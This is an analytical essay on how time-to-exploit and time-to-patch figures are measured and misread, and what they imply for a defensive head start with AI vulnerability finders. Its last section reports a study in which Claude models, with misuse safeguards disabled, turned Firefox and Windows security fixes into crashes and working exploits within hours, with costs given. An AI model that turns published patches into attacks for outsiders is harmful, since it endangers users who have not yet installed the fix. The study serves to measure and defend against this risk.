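# Time-to-exploit and time-to-patch data as a measure of what a defensive head start can achieve

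## Disclosure, patching and exploitation: the dates that are measured

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break its security, and an exploit is a program or method for doing so. The maker of the product fixes the flaw with a patch, a corrected version that every user then has to install. For about twenty years, researchers and security firms have measured how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly users patch them. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from when a flaw becomes public to the first known attack on it. Time-to-patch is the number of days until users install the patch.

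Such figures are now also used to estimate how much safer computer systems could become if chosen defenders alone had a strong AI model for some months. AI models now find flaws by the thousand, and a developer can give its strongest model to defenders before anyone else gets it, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing from April 2026. The figures show how fast attackers and defenders have moved in the past, but they are harder to use than they look. Two studies of how long exploit code takes to appear in public found medians of 2 days and 610 days, and much of the difference comes from what they counted.

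### One flaw, day by day

React is a widely used library for building websites. In late 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker could run code on many React servers without logging in. The flaw, soon nicknamed React2Shell, is listed as CVE-2025-55182 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is a good example because so many parties published dates for it.

The timeline in React (2025), *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, starts with Davidson's private report to Meta on 29 November and omits the date of discovery, as such timelines often do. Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. A fix existed by 1 December, but the React team held it back for two more days while they tested it with hosting companies and put temporary defences in place. They released the patch and announced the flaw together on 3 December.

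Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of disclosure. It is less clear whether the earliest attempts could have worked. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned on 4 December that many of the "exploits" going around were not genuine, because they worked only where a developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. Some vulnerability databases had cited them anyway. Davidson put the first real public exploit at about 30 hours after disclosure. This is consistent with *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) by the security firm Rapid7, which confirmed a working exploit on the afternoon of 4 December. The next morning, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which covers flaws with evidence of real attacks. *Multiple Threat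 Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw against the same victim within a short period.

Users took longer to patch. Later in December the cloud-security firm Wiz found roughly half of the exposed vulnerable systems still unpatched, according to the news report *Half of exposed React servers remain unpatched amid attacks*. That puts the median patch date for exposed servers somewhere in that month. There is no date for when the last server will be patched, and some owners will switch theirs off without patching them.

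"Unpatched" also overstates the danger a little. Davidson pointed out that scanners flagged some servers that were shielded by their hosting companies' built-in protections. Such protections, which block an attack but leave the flaw in place, are called mitigations. The React team told users not to depend on these protections.

### Which two dates?

Every published speed is one date minus another. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, define ten such intervals, each with exactly one start and one end, and they refuse to substitute another date when one is missing, since a metric that silently changed its start would produce values nobody could compare. React2Shell alone gives all of these:

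| Interval | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's fixing time | Private report, 29 November | Patch release, 3 December | 4 days |
| Time-to-exploit, by first attempt | Disclosure, 3 December | Attempts seen by Cloudflare | Hours |
| Disclosure to public exploit | Disclosure, 3 December | First genuine exploit, 4 December | About 30 hours |
| Time-to-exploit, by KEV listing | Disclosure, 3 December | CISA listing, 5 December | 2 days |
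| Time-to-patch, median exposed server | Patch release, 3 December | Later in December | Up to about 4 weeks |

"Time to patch" can refer to how long the maker takes to fix a flaw or how long users take to install the fix. The 2015 framework from which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy borrow their terms uses it for the maker's fixing time, and Anthropic, on its public dashboard of reported flaws, counts a flaw as patched once the maker's patch has landed. For a defensive head start, the user's installation matters because a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

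Even when the installation date is settled, time-to-patch depends on the chosen start date. Suppose a server's flaw becomes public on 1 March, the patch comes out on 11 March, the company's scanner detects the flaw on 21 March, CISA adds it to the KEV list on 31 March, and an administrator installs the patch on 10 April. The time-to-patch can correctly be given as 40 days from disclosure, 30 from patch release, 20 from detection or 10 from the KEV listing. A firm that sells scanners will naturally have the figure from detection, and a government office that answers to CISA's list will have the figure from the listing.

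The date of the first attack is the least reliable of these dates because attackers do not announce it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws, but 2,401 of those dates were only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Just 875 were direct observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attempts to attack them. A listing can come years after the first attack. CISA, for example, listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021 because its catalogue opened that day. Classification errors also distort the data. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first run, one data collector recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

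The date of the "first attack" may also refer to either a failed attempt or a break-in. In November 2026, attackers tried to exploit Java4Shell, a flaw in the programming language Java, within days of its announcement. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that no successful attack had been confirmed, although the article's browser title reads "Exploited in the Wild". Java4Shell also has more than one patch date. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) noted that Oracle had already released its patch, while Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes for their own products.

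Time-to-exploit is negative when attackers use a flaw before the date from which it is measured. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. One of its examples is an attack on Oracle's business software that began by 9 August 2025, weeks before the patch, with suspicious activity going back to 10 July. An n-day is a flaw that attackers first use after its patch is out. The patch does not always come out on the day of disclosure. If a software maker announces a flaw on Monday, attackers exploit it on Wednesday and the patch arrives on Friday, the flaw is a zero-day with a time-to-exploit of plus two days from disclosure and minus two from the patch.

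### Means, medians and survival curves

Data on many flaws or machines can be summarised by the median, which is the middle value, or the mean, which is the total divided by the number of cases. A few very long cases can raise the mean far above the median. Householder and colleagues, whose 2020 study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, looked at 3,164 flaws with public exploit code and found that the median time to publication of the exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. Most exploits appeared almost immediately, but a minority took years.

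Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own median for what sounds like the same interval is 610 days. They counted only flaws with evidence of exploitation and left out cases where the exploit code came before disclosure. They also had dates only for exploit code that their sources had recorded, so their data would miss earlier exploits posted elsewhere.

Time-to-exploit is negative when a flaw is attacked before its patch, which can make averages misleading. If one flaw is attacked 60 days before its patch and another 60 days after, their mean time-to-exploit is zero, even though neither was attacked near patch day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report positive and negative intervals separately.

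Average patching times have a different problem, because they leave out machines that are never patched. In a hypothetical group of ten servers with the same flaw, nine owners install the patch on days 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 14, 30, 60 and 120, and the tenth never does. Half the servers have the patch by day 8, so the median is 8 days. The mean is 27 days, but it covers only the nine patched servers. An analyst who stops collecting data on day 30 and averages the seven installations completed by then gets a mean of 9 days, a third of the earlier figure, even though no server was patched any sooner.

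A survival curve counts every server, including those not yet patched, and plots the share still unpatched after each number of days. Here that share is 60% after a week, 30% after 30 days and 20% after 90 days, and it eventually levels off at 10%. The right-hand end of the curve matters at least as much as the middle, because attackers can choose their targets from the servers that are still unpatched.

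### The 90-day convention

Much of this timeline follows from a custom called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and sets a deadline for publishing the details. The deadline pressures the maker to fix the flaw, and keeping the details private until then is meant to prevent attackers from learning about it while the maker writes a patch and users install it.

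The conventional disclosure deadline is 90 days, but versions differ in the starting point and the wait after a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the custom as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 90 days from the report, or 30 days after a patch that meets that deadline. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, had a similar "90 + 30" rule from 2021. If a vendor releases a patch on day 20, the details come out on about day 65 under the 45-day custom and on day 50 under the 30-day rule.

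In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complained that Anthropic promised in one sentence to share details after 90 days or a patch, "whichever comes first", and in another to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are consistent only if "details" means less in the first sentence than in the second. Garrity also found several entries where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because the maker had already found the flaw independently. For those entries, the maker's time to patch would be negative.

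In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish exactly 90 days after each report, regardless of when the flaw was patched, with the period falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its deadline to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, and the wait after a patch to 30 days. Both made the change mainly because a flaw that one AI model can find, another probably can too, so they can no longer count on flaws staying secret for three months. Both keep a seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack. Anthropic's new periods apply only to reports from 1 January 2027, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure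 for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, so its 2026 reports keep the 90-day and 45-day terms.

### Why a patch also informs attackers

A patch changes the program where the flaw was, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can work back to the mistake. With open-source software, the comparison is public as soon as a programmer saves the fix to the shared code, which may be well before any announcement. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs whose fixes could be retrieved from the code-hosting site GitHub. In 97.1% of cases the fix was visible before the CVE was published, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. The sample covers only flaws with a public fix on GitHub, so the finding does not carry over to closed products such as Windows.

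Users cannot always install a fix that is already visible. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in components from Maven, the main Java repository, and found that 106 of them, a little under a fifth, had a corrected release only after public disclosure. Projects that relied on those components waited weeks to months for a version they could adopt.

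The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given device. Silvanovich now considers zero days from patch to exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how quickly attackers work. On that view, withholding the technical write-up for 30 days gives users a false sense of secrecy, and Project Zero has stopped doing it. Anthropic still waits before publishing its write-ups. The disagreement is about whether enough attackers need the write-up. If all of them can work from the patch alone, withholding the write-up mainly hinders defenders, but if some cannot, the extra month still protects people who install slowly.

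### The exclusive-access window

An exclusive-access window is a period when selected defenders can use an AI capability that attackers cannot yet obtain. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* that it created one because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and because similar models would soon come from other developers. The window is therefore temporary by design and lasts a matter of months.

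The window protects a device from a flaw only if someone finds the flaw, the maker fixes it, and the owner installs the fix before the window closes. Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 30 of the window, the maker takes 45 days to release a patch, and a hospital takes another 60 to install it. The hospital is safe from that flaw on day 135. If attackers get a comparable model on day 120, the hospital's fix is 15 days late, even though defenders found the flaw in the first month.

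The hospital may be at risk earlier than that. The patch becomes public on day 75, and an attacker who could never have found the flaw unaided may then be able to work it out from the patch with tools already on the market. The window keeps the discovery private only until that point. For the next 60 days, the hospital's safety depends on how long attackers take to turn the published fix into an attack.

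## How soon flaws are attacked: Mandiant, VulnCheck and the Zero Day Clock

Several organisations publish a figure for how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. The latest figures range from a week before the patch to 80 days after the flaw became public. All are based on records of attacks, and two use the same list. The figures differ mostly because each organisation has its own way of choosing flaws, setting the start date and grouping flaws by year.

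### Mandiant's average

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, publishes the best-known data series on time-to-exploit. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020–21, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it fell to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes this to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out.

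Mandiant measures from the day of the patch, so a zero-day counts as a negative number and an n-day as a positive one. Zero-days were in its sample from the start. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, 58% of which were zero-days.

The rule for choosing flaws changed. The 2020 study took any flaw that attackers had exploited, or that had received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. This included some very old flaws, such as CVE-2010-1871 and CVE-2012-0874, which attackers first used in 2019, many years after they were patched. In a group of 60, a single flaw first attacked nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the mean. It isn't clear whether Mandiant included those two flaws in its 63-day average.

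The 2023 sample consists of 138 flaws disclosed that year, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to a summary by the Google community manager matthewnichols (2024), *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*. The definition of a zero-day leaves out products that their makers no longer support. The study came out in October 2024, so it could not include any flaw first attacked two years or more after disclosure.

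The five-day average also rests on imprecise dates. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that reports of a first attack often give only the month or quarter, and that some of the 138 dates are estimates. Mandiant considers its figures conservative because the first attack on a flaw may have come before the first one anyone noticed.

For n-days alone, Mandiant's own figures show much less change. In the 2018–19 sample, attackers exploited 12% of all the flaws in the first week after the patch and another 15% by the end of the first month. Since 42% of the sample were n-days, attackers exploited 29% of the n-days within a week and 64% within a month. The figures for 2023 were 29% and 56%. The drop from 64% to 56% means little because the samples are small, with about 25 n-days in the first and 41 in the second, but the figures show no sign of a tenfold acceleration.

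The two periods differ at the slow end of the range. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the exploited flaws went more than six months without an attack, according to CPO Magazine, while only two of the 2023 n-days did. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives faster n-day attacks as one reason for the fall from 32 days to 5. That may be right for the comparison with 2021–22, but counting only recent flaws would also remove slow cases, even if attackers were no faster.

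### How a mean turns negative

The other reason for the fall is that zero-days became a larger share of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data, rising from 62% in 2021 and 2022 to 70% in 2023, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an advisory from the "Five Eyes" governments (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that also found an increase. The majority of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had begun as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022.

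A negative mean can hide the time users have to patch n-days. In an invented example, attackers first exploit 70% of flaws (the zero-days) 20 days before the patch and the other 30% (the n-days) 23 days after it. The mean is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 23, or about minus 7 days, yet users have more than three weeks to patch the n-days. Faster patching would not have stopped the first attacks on the zero-days.

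If the timings stay the same but only 58% of the flaws are zero-days, as in Mandiant's first study, the mean is about minus 2 days. Raising the share of zero-days from 58% to 70% therefore lowers the mean by five days, even though no attacker has become faster.

The size of the negative numbers is also a poor measure of attackers' speed. A zero-day attack counts as minus 20 if the patch comes 20 days after it. That gap depends on how long the attack went unnoticed and how long the maker then took to write a fix. If investigators get better at tracing old break-ins, they will find earlier first attacks and the mean will fall again. SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* attributes the larger share of zero-days partly to better detection.

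Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit can fall without a rise in zero-days. Google's count of zero-days fell from 98 in 2023 to 75 in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, yet Mandiant's mean went below zero that year. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 for 2025, within the 60 to 100 a year it had seen for five years.

Attackers also keep exploiting a zero-day after it is patched. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. An organisation that the early groups had not attacked could still protect itself by patching. Every figure in this area is based on the date of the first known attack on anyone, and most users are attacked later than that, if at all.

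In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) found that coordinated disclosure was 56% effective when they scored each flaw as a success or failure. At the level of individual machines, it prevented 95% of the exploit traffic.

### VulnCheck and Rapid7

VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on exploited flaws, sorts them by when evidence of an attack appeared. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 flaws that the firm added to its KEV list between January and June 2026. For 23.43% of them, the first evidence appeared on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median lag from publication to evidence fell from 120 days to 80.

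The falling share suggests slower attackers and the falling median suggests faster ones. The counts behind them show how both came about. (VulnCheck's chart does not label the older counts, but their total and shares fit 2025.)

| Lag from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or attack came first | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
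| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

By day 31 after publication, attackers had started attacking 38% of the flaws in 2025 and 39% in 2026, almost no change. The median fell because fewer of the newly listed flaws were very old. The share more than two years past publication fell from 26% to 19%, while the share between one month and one year grew.

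One row does look like acceleration. Attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between day 1 and day 31 in six months of 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. But the number of published CVEs also rose by 45% over the previous half-year, so attackers had more flaws to choose from.

VulnCheck also grouped CVEs by publication date and counted how many had evidence of an attack within 31 days. The count was about 200 for the first half of 2026, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. By this measure, early exploitation has neither increased with the growing number of new CVEs nor sped up.

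VulnCheck's sample is quite different from Mandiant's. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those were in WordPress plugins. Patchstack, a company that tracks such plugins, was the first to report 70 of the attacks, while CISA was first for 19. Mandiant's 2023 sample is less than a third the size, and about 40% of its flaws were in products from the largest technology companies. Flaws in a small website's plugin and flaws in Windows attract different attackers, who have no reason to move at the same pace.

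The security firm Rapid7 reports a much shorter time in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026). The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA was 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

Rapid7's 5 days is much shorter than VulnCheck's 80 because the two figures cover different flaws. Rapid7 counts only newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, which excludes old flaws that attackers have just rediscovered. For the same flaws, Rapid7's interval should be the longer one, because it runs until CISA lists a flaw, which happens only after an attack. CISA's list is also far from complete. VulnCheck saw attacks on its own decoy machines that used 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

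Rapid7's trend also needs some caution. Its count of exploited flaws rises from 7 in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. Other sources record hundreds of exploited flaws with 2022 CVE numbers, so the early part of Rapid7's series covers only a small share of the flaws attackers were exploiting.

### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, a website that several well-known security experts have endorsed, shows the steepest fall in median time-to-exploit. The yearly table in its *Methodology* puts the median at 771 days for 2018, 231 for 2020, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. *The Collapse*, the site's narrative account, gives 4 hours for 2024.

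The Clock takes much of its data from VulnCheck's list, which has a median of 80 days for early 2026. The two differ in how they assign a flaw to a year. If attackers first use a 2019 flaw in 2026, VulnCheck counts the seven-year lag towards 2026, while the Clock counts it towards 2019, the year in the CVE number. Old flaws therefore raise VulnCheck's medians for recent years but the Clock's figures for early years.

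Another problem with the early years is that few people kept lists of exploited flaws at the time. The Clock uses the date of CISA's listing as a sign of exploitation, even for flaws that were already years old when the catalogue opened on 3 November 2021. A flaw published on 1 July 2018 and listed on opening day gets a time-to-exploit of 1,221 days, while one published on 1 July 2021 and listed the same day gets 125. Both figures depend only on the publication and listing dates, so they don't show when the attacks happened.

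For flaws published before 2022, the Clock also fills such gaps with the dates when exploit code was published, so the event it counts as the exploit is not the same for all years. An earlier version, described on the site's "about" page, went further and counted the day someone posted demonstration code on GitHub as the day of the exploit.

Two other studies suggest that attackers were already much quicker than the Clock's early medians imply. Kenna Security and Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* (2026) is a re-posted copy of older research on flaws disclosed in 2019, which InfoQ's *The Attacker Defender Divide* (2021) covered when it was new. It found that about half of the exploited flaws were first attacked within 30 days, while the Clock's median for 2019 is 485 days. The shares exploited at or before disclosure are similar, about a quarter for Kenna and Cyentia and 22% on the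 Clock, so the gap comes from flaws exploited after disclosure. Kenna and Cyentia tracked attacks for about 15 months and would have missed any that came later. The true median for 2019 probably lies between a month and 485 days.

The other study is older still, from a time when Internet Explorer was among the products that attackers turned to fastest. Defenders already had about a week's warning then. eWeek's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* reported average delays of 6.5 days for proprietary software and 9.5 days for open-source software.

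Jericho (2026) makes several of these complaints at length in *Zero Day Clock*. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, but the objections are easy to check. The Clock's website gave two definitions of time-to-exploit that involve four different dates. In one place it was the gap between CVE disclosure and confirmed exploitation, and in another it was the gap between public disclosure and an available exploit.

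Jericho also compared counts of zero-days for 2024. The Clock had 320 and VulnDB had 89. Google's 75 is close to VulnDB's number. Two of the Clock's rules help to explain the excess:

- It starts from the date in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that flaws take 15 days on average to appear there. If a maker announces a flaw on 1 June, attackers exploit it on 10 June and the NVD publishes it on 16 June, the Clock records an attack six days before disclosure.
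- It counts an attack on the day of publication as a zero-day, even if the patch was already out that morning.

Average time to exploit can differ widely depending on whether it is counted from the patch or the official advisory. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied exploit code in a public archive and found that it appeared on average 37 days after the patch. The Clock's *The Collapse* quotes another of the firm's findings, that public exploits appeared on average 23 days before the official advisory.

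### Slow attacks that have not happened yet

Suppose attackers never get faster or slower. In this invented example, ten flaws become public on 1 January every year. Attackers use two of them immediately and the others after 5, 20, 60, 120, 300, 500, 900 and 1,500 days. An analyst collects the data on 1 July 2026 and sorts the flaws by year of disclosure.

| Year of disclosure | Attacked so far | Median lag | Mean lag | Share attacked at once | Attacked within 31 days |
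|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 90 days | 341 days | 20% | 4 |
| 2024 | 9 | 60 days | 212 days | 22% | 4 |
| 2025 | 8 | 40 days | 126 days | 25% | 4 |
| 2026 | 6 | 12.5 days | 34 days | 33% | 4 |

The median appears to fall by more than 80% and the mean by 90%, and the share of immediate attacks goes up. The arithmetic is correct, but the data are truncated because the four slowest attacks on the 2026 flaws will not begin until late October 2026.

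Time-to-exploit data is harder to correct for flaws that haven't been attacked yet than patching data is for servers still waiting for a patch. A survival curve can include those servers, but nobody knows which of this year's unattacked flaws attackers will eventually use, and most will never be used.

Sorting flaws by year of disclosure gives older flaws more time to attract an attack. In the Clock's May 2026 table, the 2018 flaws had had about eight years and the 2026 flaws at most a few months. The table had only 44 flaws from 2026, so their average time to exploit has varied widely. Jericho quoted 1.6 days in March, the May table had 2.4, and by August Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, was reporting minus 23 hours.

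Gerlach concedes that the figures for recent years are biased downwards. This bias can push a mean below zero when the data include both negative and positive numbers, so Gerlach is wrong to argue that it can only pull an average towards zero. For example, if attackers use two flaws 10 days before disclosure and a third 100 days after it, the mean is plus 27 days. An analyst who calculates the mean before the third flaw is attacked gets minus 10 days.

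Mandiant's series has a milder form of the same bias. Onapsis' *More Aggressive Time-to-Exploit Vulnerability Trends Affect Oracle and SAP Security Too* dates the study covering 2021 and 2022, which came out in 2023, to 28 September, so the oldest flaws in that study had had almost 33 months to be attacked. The oldest flaws in the study covering 2023 had had less than 22 months. The difference is too small to explain a fall from 32 days to 5 by itself, but it pushes in the same direction as the larger share of zero-days.

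Truncation alone doesn't explain the Clock's figures either. If it did, the number of immediate attacks would stay level, as in the last column of the invented table. The Clock's percentages imply that about 50 flaws were attacked on or before publication in 2018 and about 300 in 2024. Attackers may have exploited more flaws immediately, but better recording seems to explain most of the increase, because the Clock's main sources did not exist in 2018 and Google's count of zero-days stayed between 60 and 100 a year through the second half of the period.

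The simplest remedy is to count attacks within a fixed window that has already ended for every flaw. VulnCheck's figure of about 200 within 31 days nearly does this, but flaws from late June 2026 had not had their full month by the end of the half-year, and evidence of attacks often turns up late. VulnCheck expects the newest counts to grow. Both problems lower the count for the latest period, so the final number for early 2026 may turn out somewhat higher than in 2024 and 2025.

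### How much of the fall came before AI agents

Even taken at face value, the published declines mostly predate AI systems that could write exploits by themselves. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) lists an AI agent exploiting known flaws from their descriptions as a milestone of April 2024, and accepts that the window was already closing before such agents arrived. By 2023 the Clock's median had fallen 99% of the way from 771 days to zero, and Mandiant's mean had fallen from 63 days to 5, on its way to minus 7. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches came directly from AI.

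The old trend is a poor basis for forecasts about AI because much of the curve came from changes in record-keeping, the mix of flaws and the length of follow-up. Extending it, as the Zero Day Clock does, therefore doesn't show how quickly an attacker with a strong model will work. The flat count from early 2026 is more relevant, but it covers only the first months after such models began finding flaws in bulk, when many of those flaws had not yet been made public.

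Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of exploit code and the timing of attacks. Attackers quickly used one n-day, a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin (CVE-2023-28121), once exploit code was out, because the attack was simple and they could automate it. Another, in Fortinet's firewall software (CVE-2023-27997), drew attention and public exploits at once, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to corrupt the device's memory precisely and get past several built-in protections. Some of the delay before attacks has therefore been the time skilled people needed to make an exploit work reliably.

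### Which figure to use

No single number covers all the questions that people put to these data.

| Question | Suitable measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often do attackers strike before a patch exists? | Share of zero-days, judged by the patch date | 70% of the exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied |
| If attackers wait for the patch, how long do users have? | N-days alone, timed from the patch | First attack within a day for 12%, a week for 29% and a month for 56% of those from 2023 (CPO Magazine) |
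| Are attackers getting faster from year to year? | Number of flaws attacked within a fixed window | About 200 within 31 days, roughly level since 2024 (VulnCheck) |
| How old are the flaws that attackers are taking up now? | Median lag, sorted by date of attack | 80 days since publication (VulnCheck) |
| How soon does CISA list a serious new flaw? | Publication to CISA listing | Median of 5 days, among flaws that it lists (Rapid7) |

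Mandiant's figure of minus 7 is not in the table because it combines the answers to the first two questions. A change in either answer can move the figure, and a reader cannot tell which one changed.

The n-day row matters most for an exclusive-access window, because a flaw that only defenders have found will normally be an n-day if attackers ever use it. For 44% of the 2023 n-days, the first known attack came more than a month after the patch. That figure covers only flaws that attackers eventually used, so the chance that any given patched flaw is attacked within a month is much lower than the remaining 56%. It also reflects the tools attackers had in 2023 and 2024, when a flaw like the Fortinet one could still take them a long time to exploit.

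## How quickly AI models turn a published fix into an attack

Part of the delay between a patch and the first attack has been the time skilled people needed to build an exploit. In 2026, AI models built exploits in hours, first in laboratory tests and then in a campaign that broke into servers at 395 organisations.

### What a patch gives away

If the new version of a program rejects file names longer than 255 characters, the old one probably mishandled them. Anyone can read such a change in open-source software. Makers of closed-source software ship only compiled programs, which lack the names and comments that make code readable, so an analyst first has to reconstruct roughly what the code does.

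Real updates are messier than this example. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 flaws from open-source projects, and the median fix changed 1,003 lines of code across about 30 files. Much of that change was presumably unrelated to the flaw.

Once attackers have found the mistake, they need a proof of concept, which is an input that reliably triggers the mistake and usually crashes the program. A crash alone rarely gets them anything, so the last step is to turn the crash into control of the machine. AI models are much better at producing the crash than at taking control.

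Wijayadi and colleagues say that turning a fix into an attack traditionally took days or weeks of expert analysis per flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) also describes the work as slow, but two of its three examples are weak. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, but its makers reused an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency and was older than the patch. The paper also cites Mandiant's 2020 study as finding that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. This looks like a mistake, because Mandiant's percentages imply that about 16 of the 25 were exploited within a month. The third example is Citrix Bleed in 2023, for which a public exploit took about two weeks.

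### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

The most detailed measurement so far is a June 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The models had the changed code and copies of the program from before and after each fix. They had no internet access, and the only description they had of each flaw was its severity rating and the component it was in.

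The Windows half of the study used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. The models had no source code and worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the old version, a list of which functions had changed and Microsoft's short public advisory. In both halves, each model had three attempts at each flaw, and Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were switched off.

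| | Firefox, 18 fixes | Windows, 21 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes by Claude Mythos Preview | 14, the first in 12 minutes and the last in about 3 hours | 18, the first in 31 minutes and the last within 6 hours |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8, the first in just under an hour and the last in about 12 hours | 8, at about $2,000 each |
| Crashes by Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
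| Delay on the defenders' side | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | 7 days from release to 90% of a managed fleet |

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Opus 4.8 was its best public one. Opus 4.5, an older model, produced crashes for only 2 of the Firefox flaws. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 flaws and Opus 4.8 on 1.

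The last row gives two different delays. Mozilla puts a fix into Firefox's public source code before it ships the new version, so attackers could read the fix a median of 19 days before users could install it. For the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited first, an attacker who started when the fix appeared would have had 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. Only Mozilla can shorten this delay, and it has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

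The Windows delay comes after the patch is released. Xiao and colleagues took it from Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates company computers and is probably faster than most. It typically offers a patch to 90% of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update.

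The hours in the table come from the fastest of three attempts, and Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately. The 12 hours for Firefox is the time for the slowest of the eight exploits, so an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once to finish in that time. With AI agents, this requires money but no extra staff. Producing crashes for all 18 Windows flaws cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight Firefox exploits cost $15,700.

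Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. This overstates their results, because Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows ones. None of the working exploits would be a complete break-in on its own. The Firefox tests covered only the JavaScript engine, and an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user.

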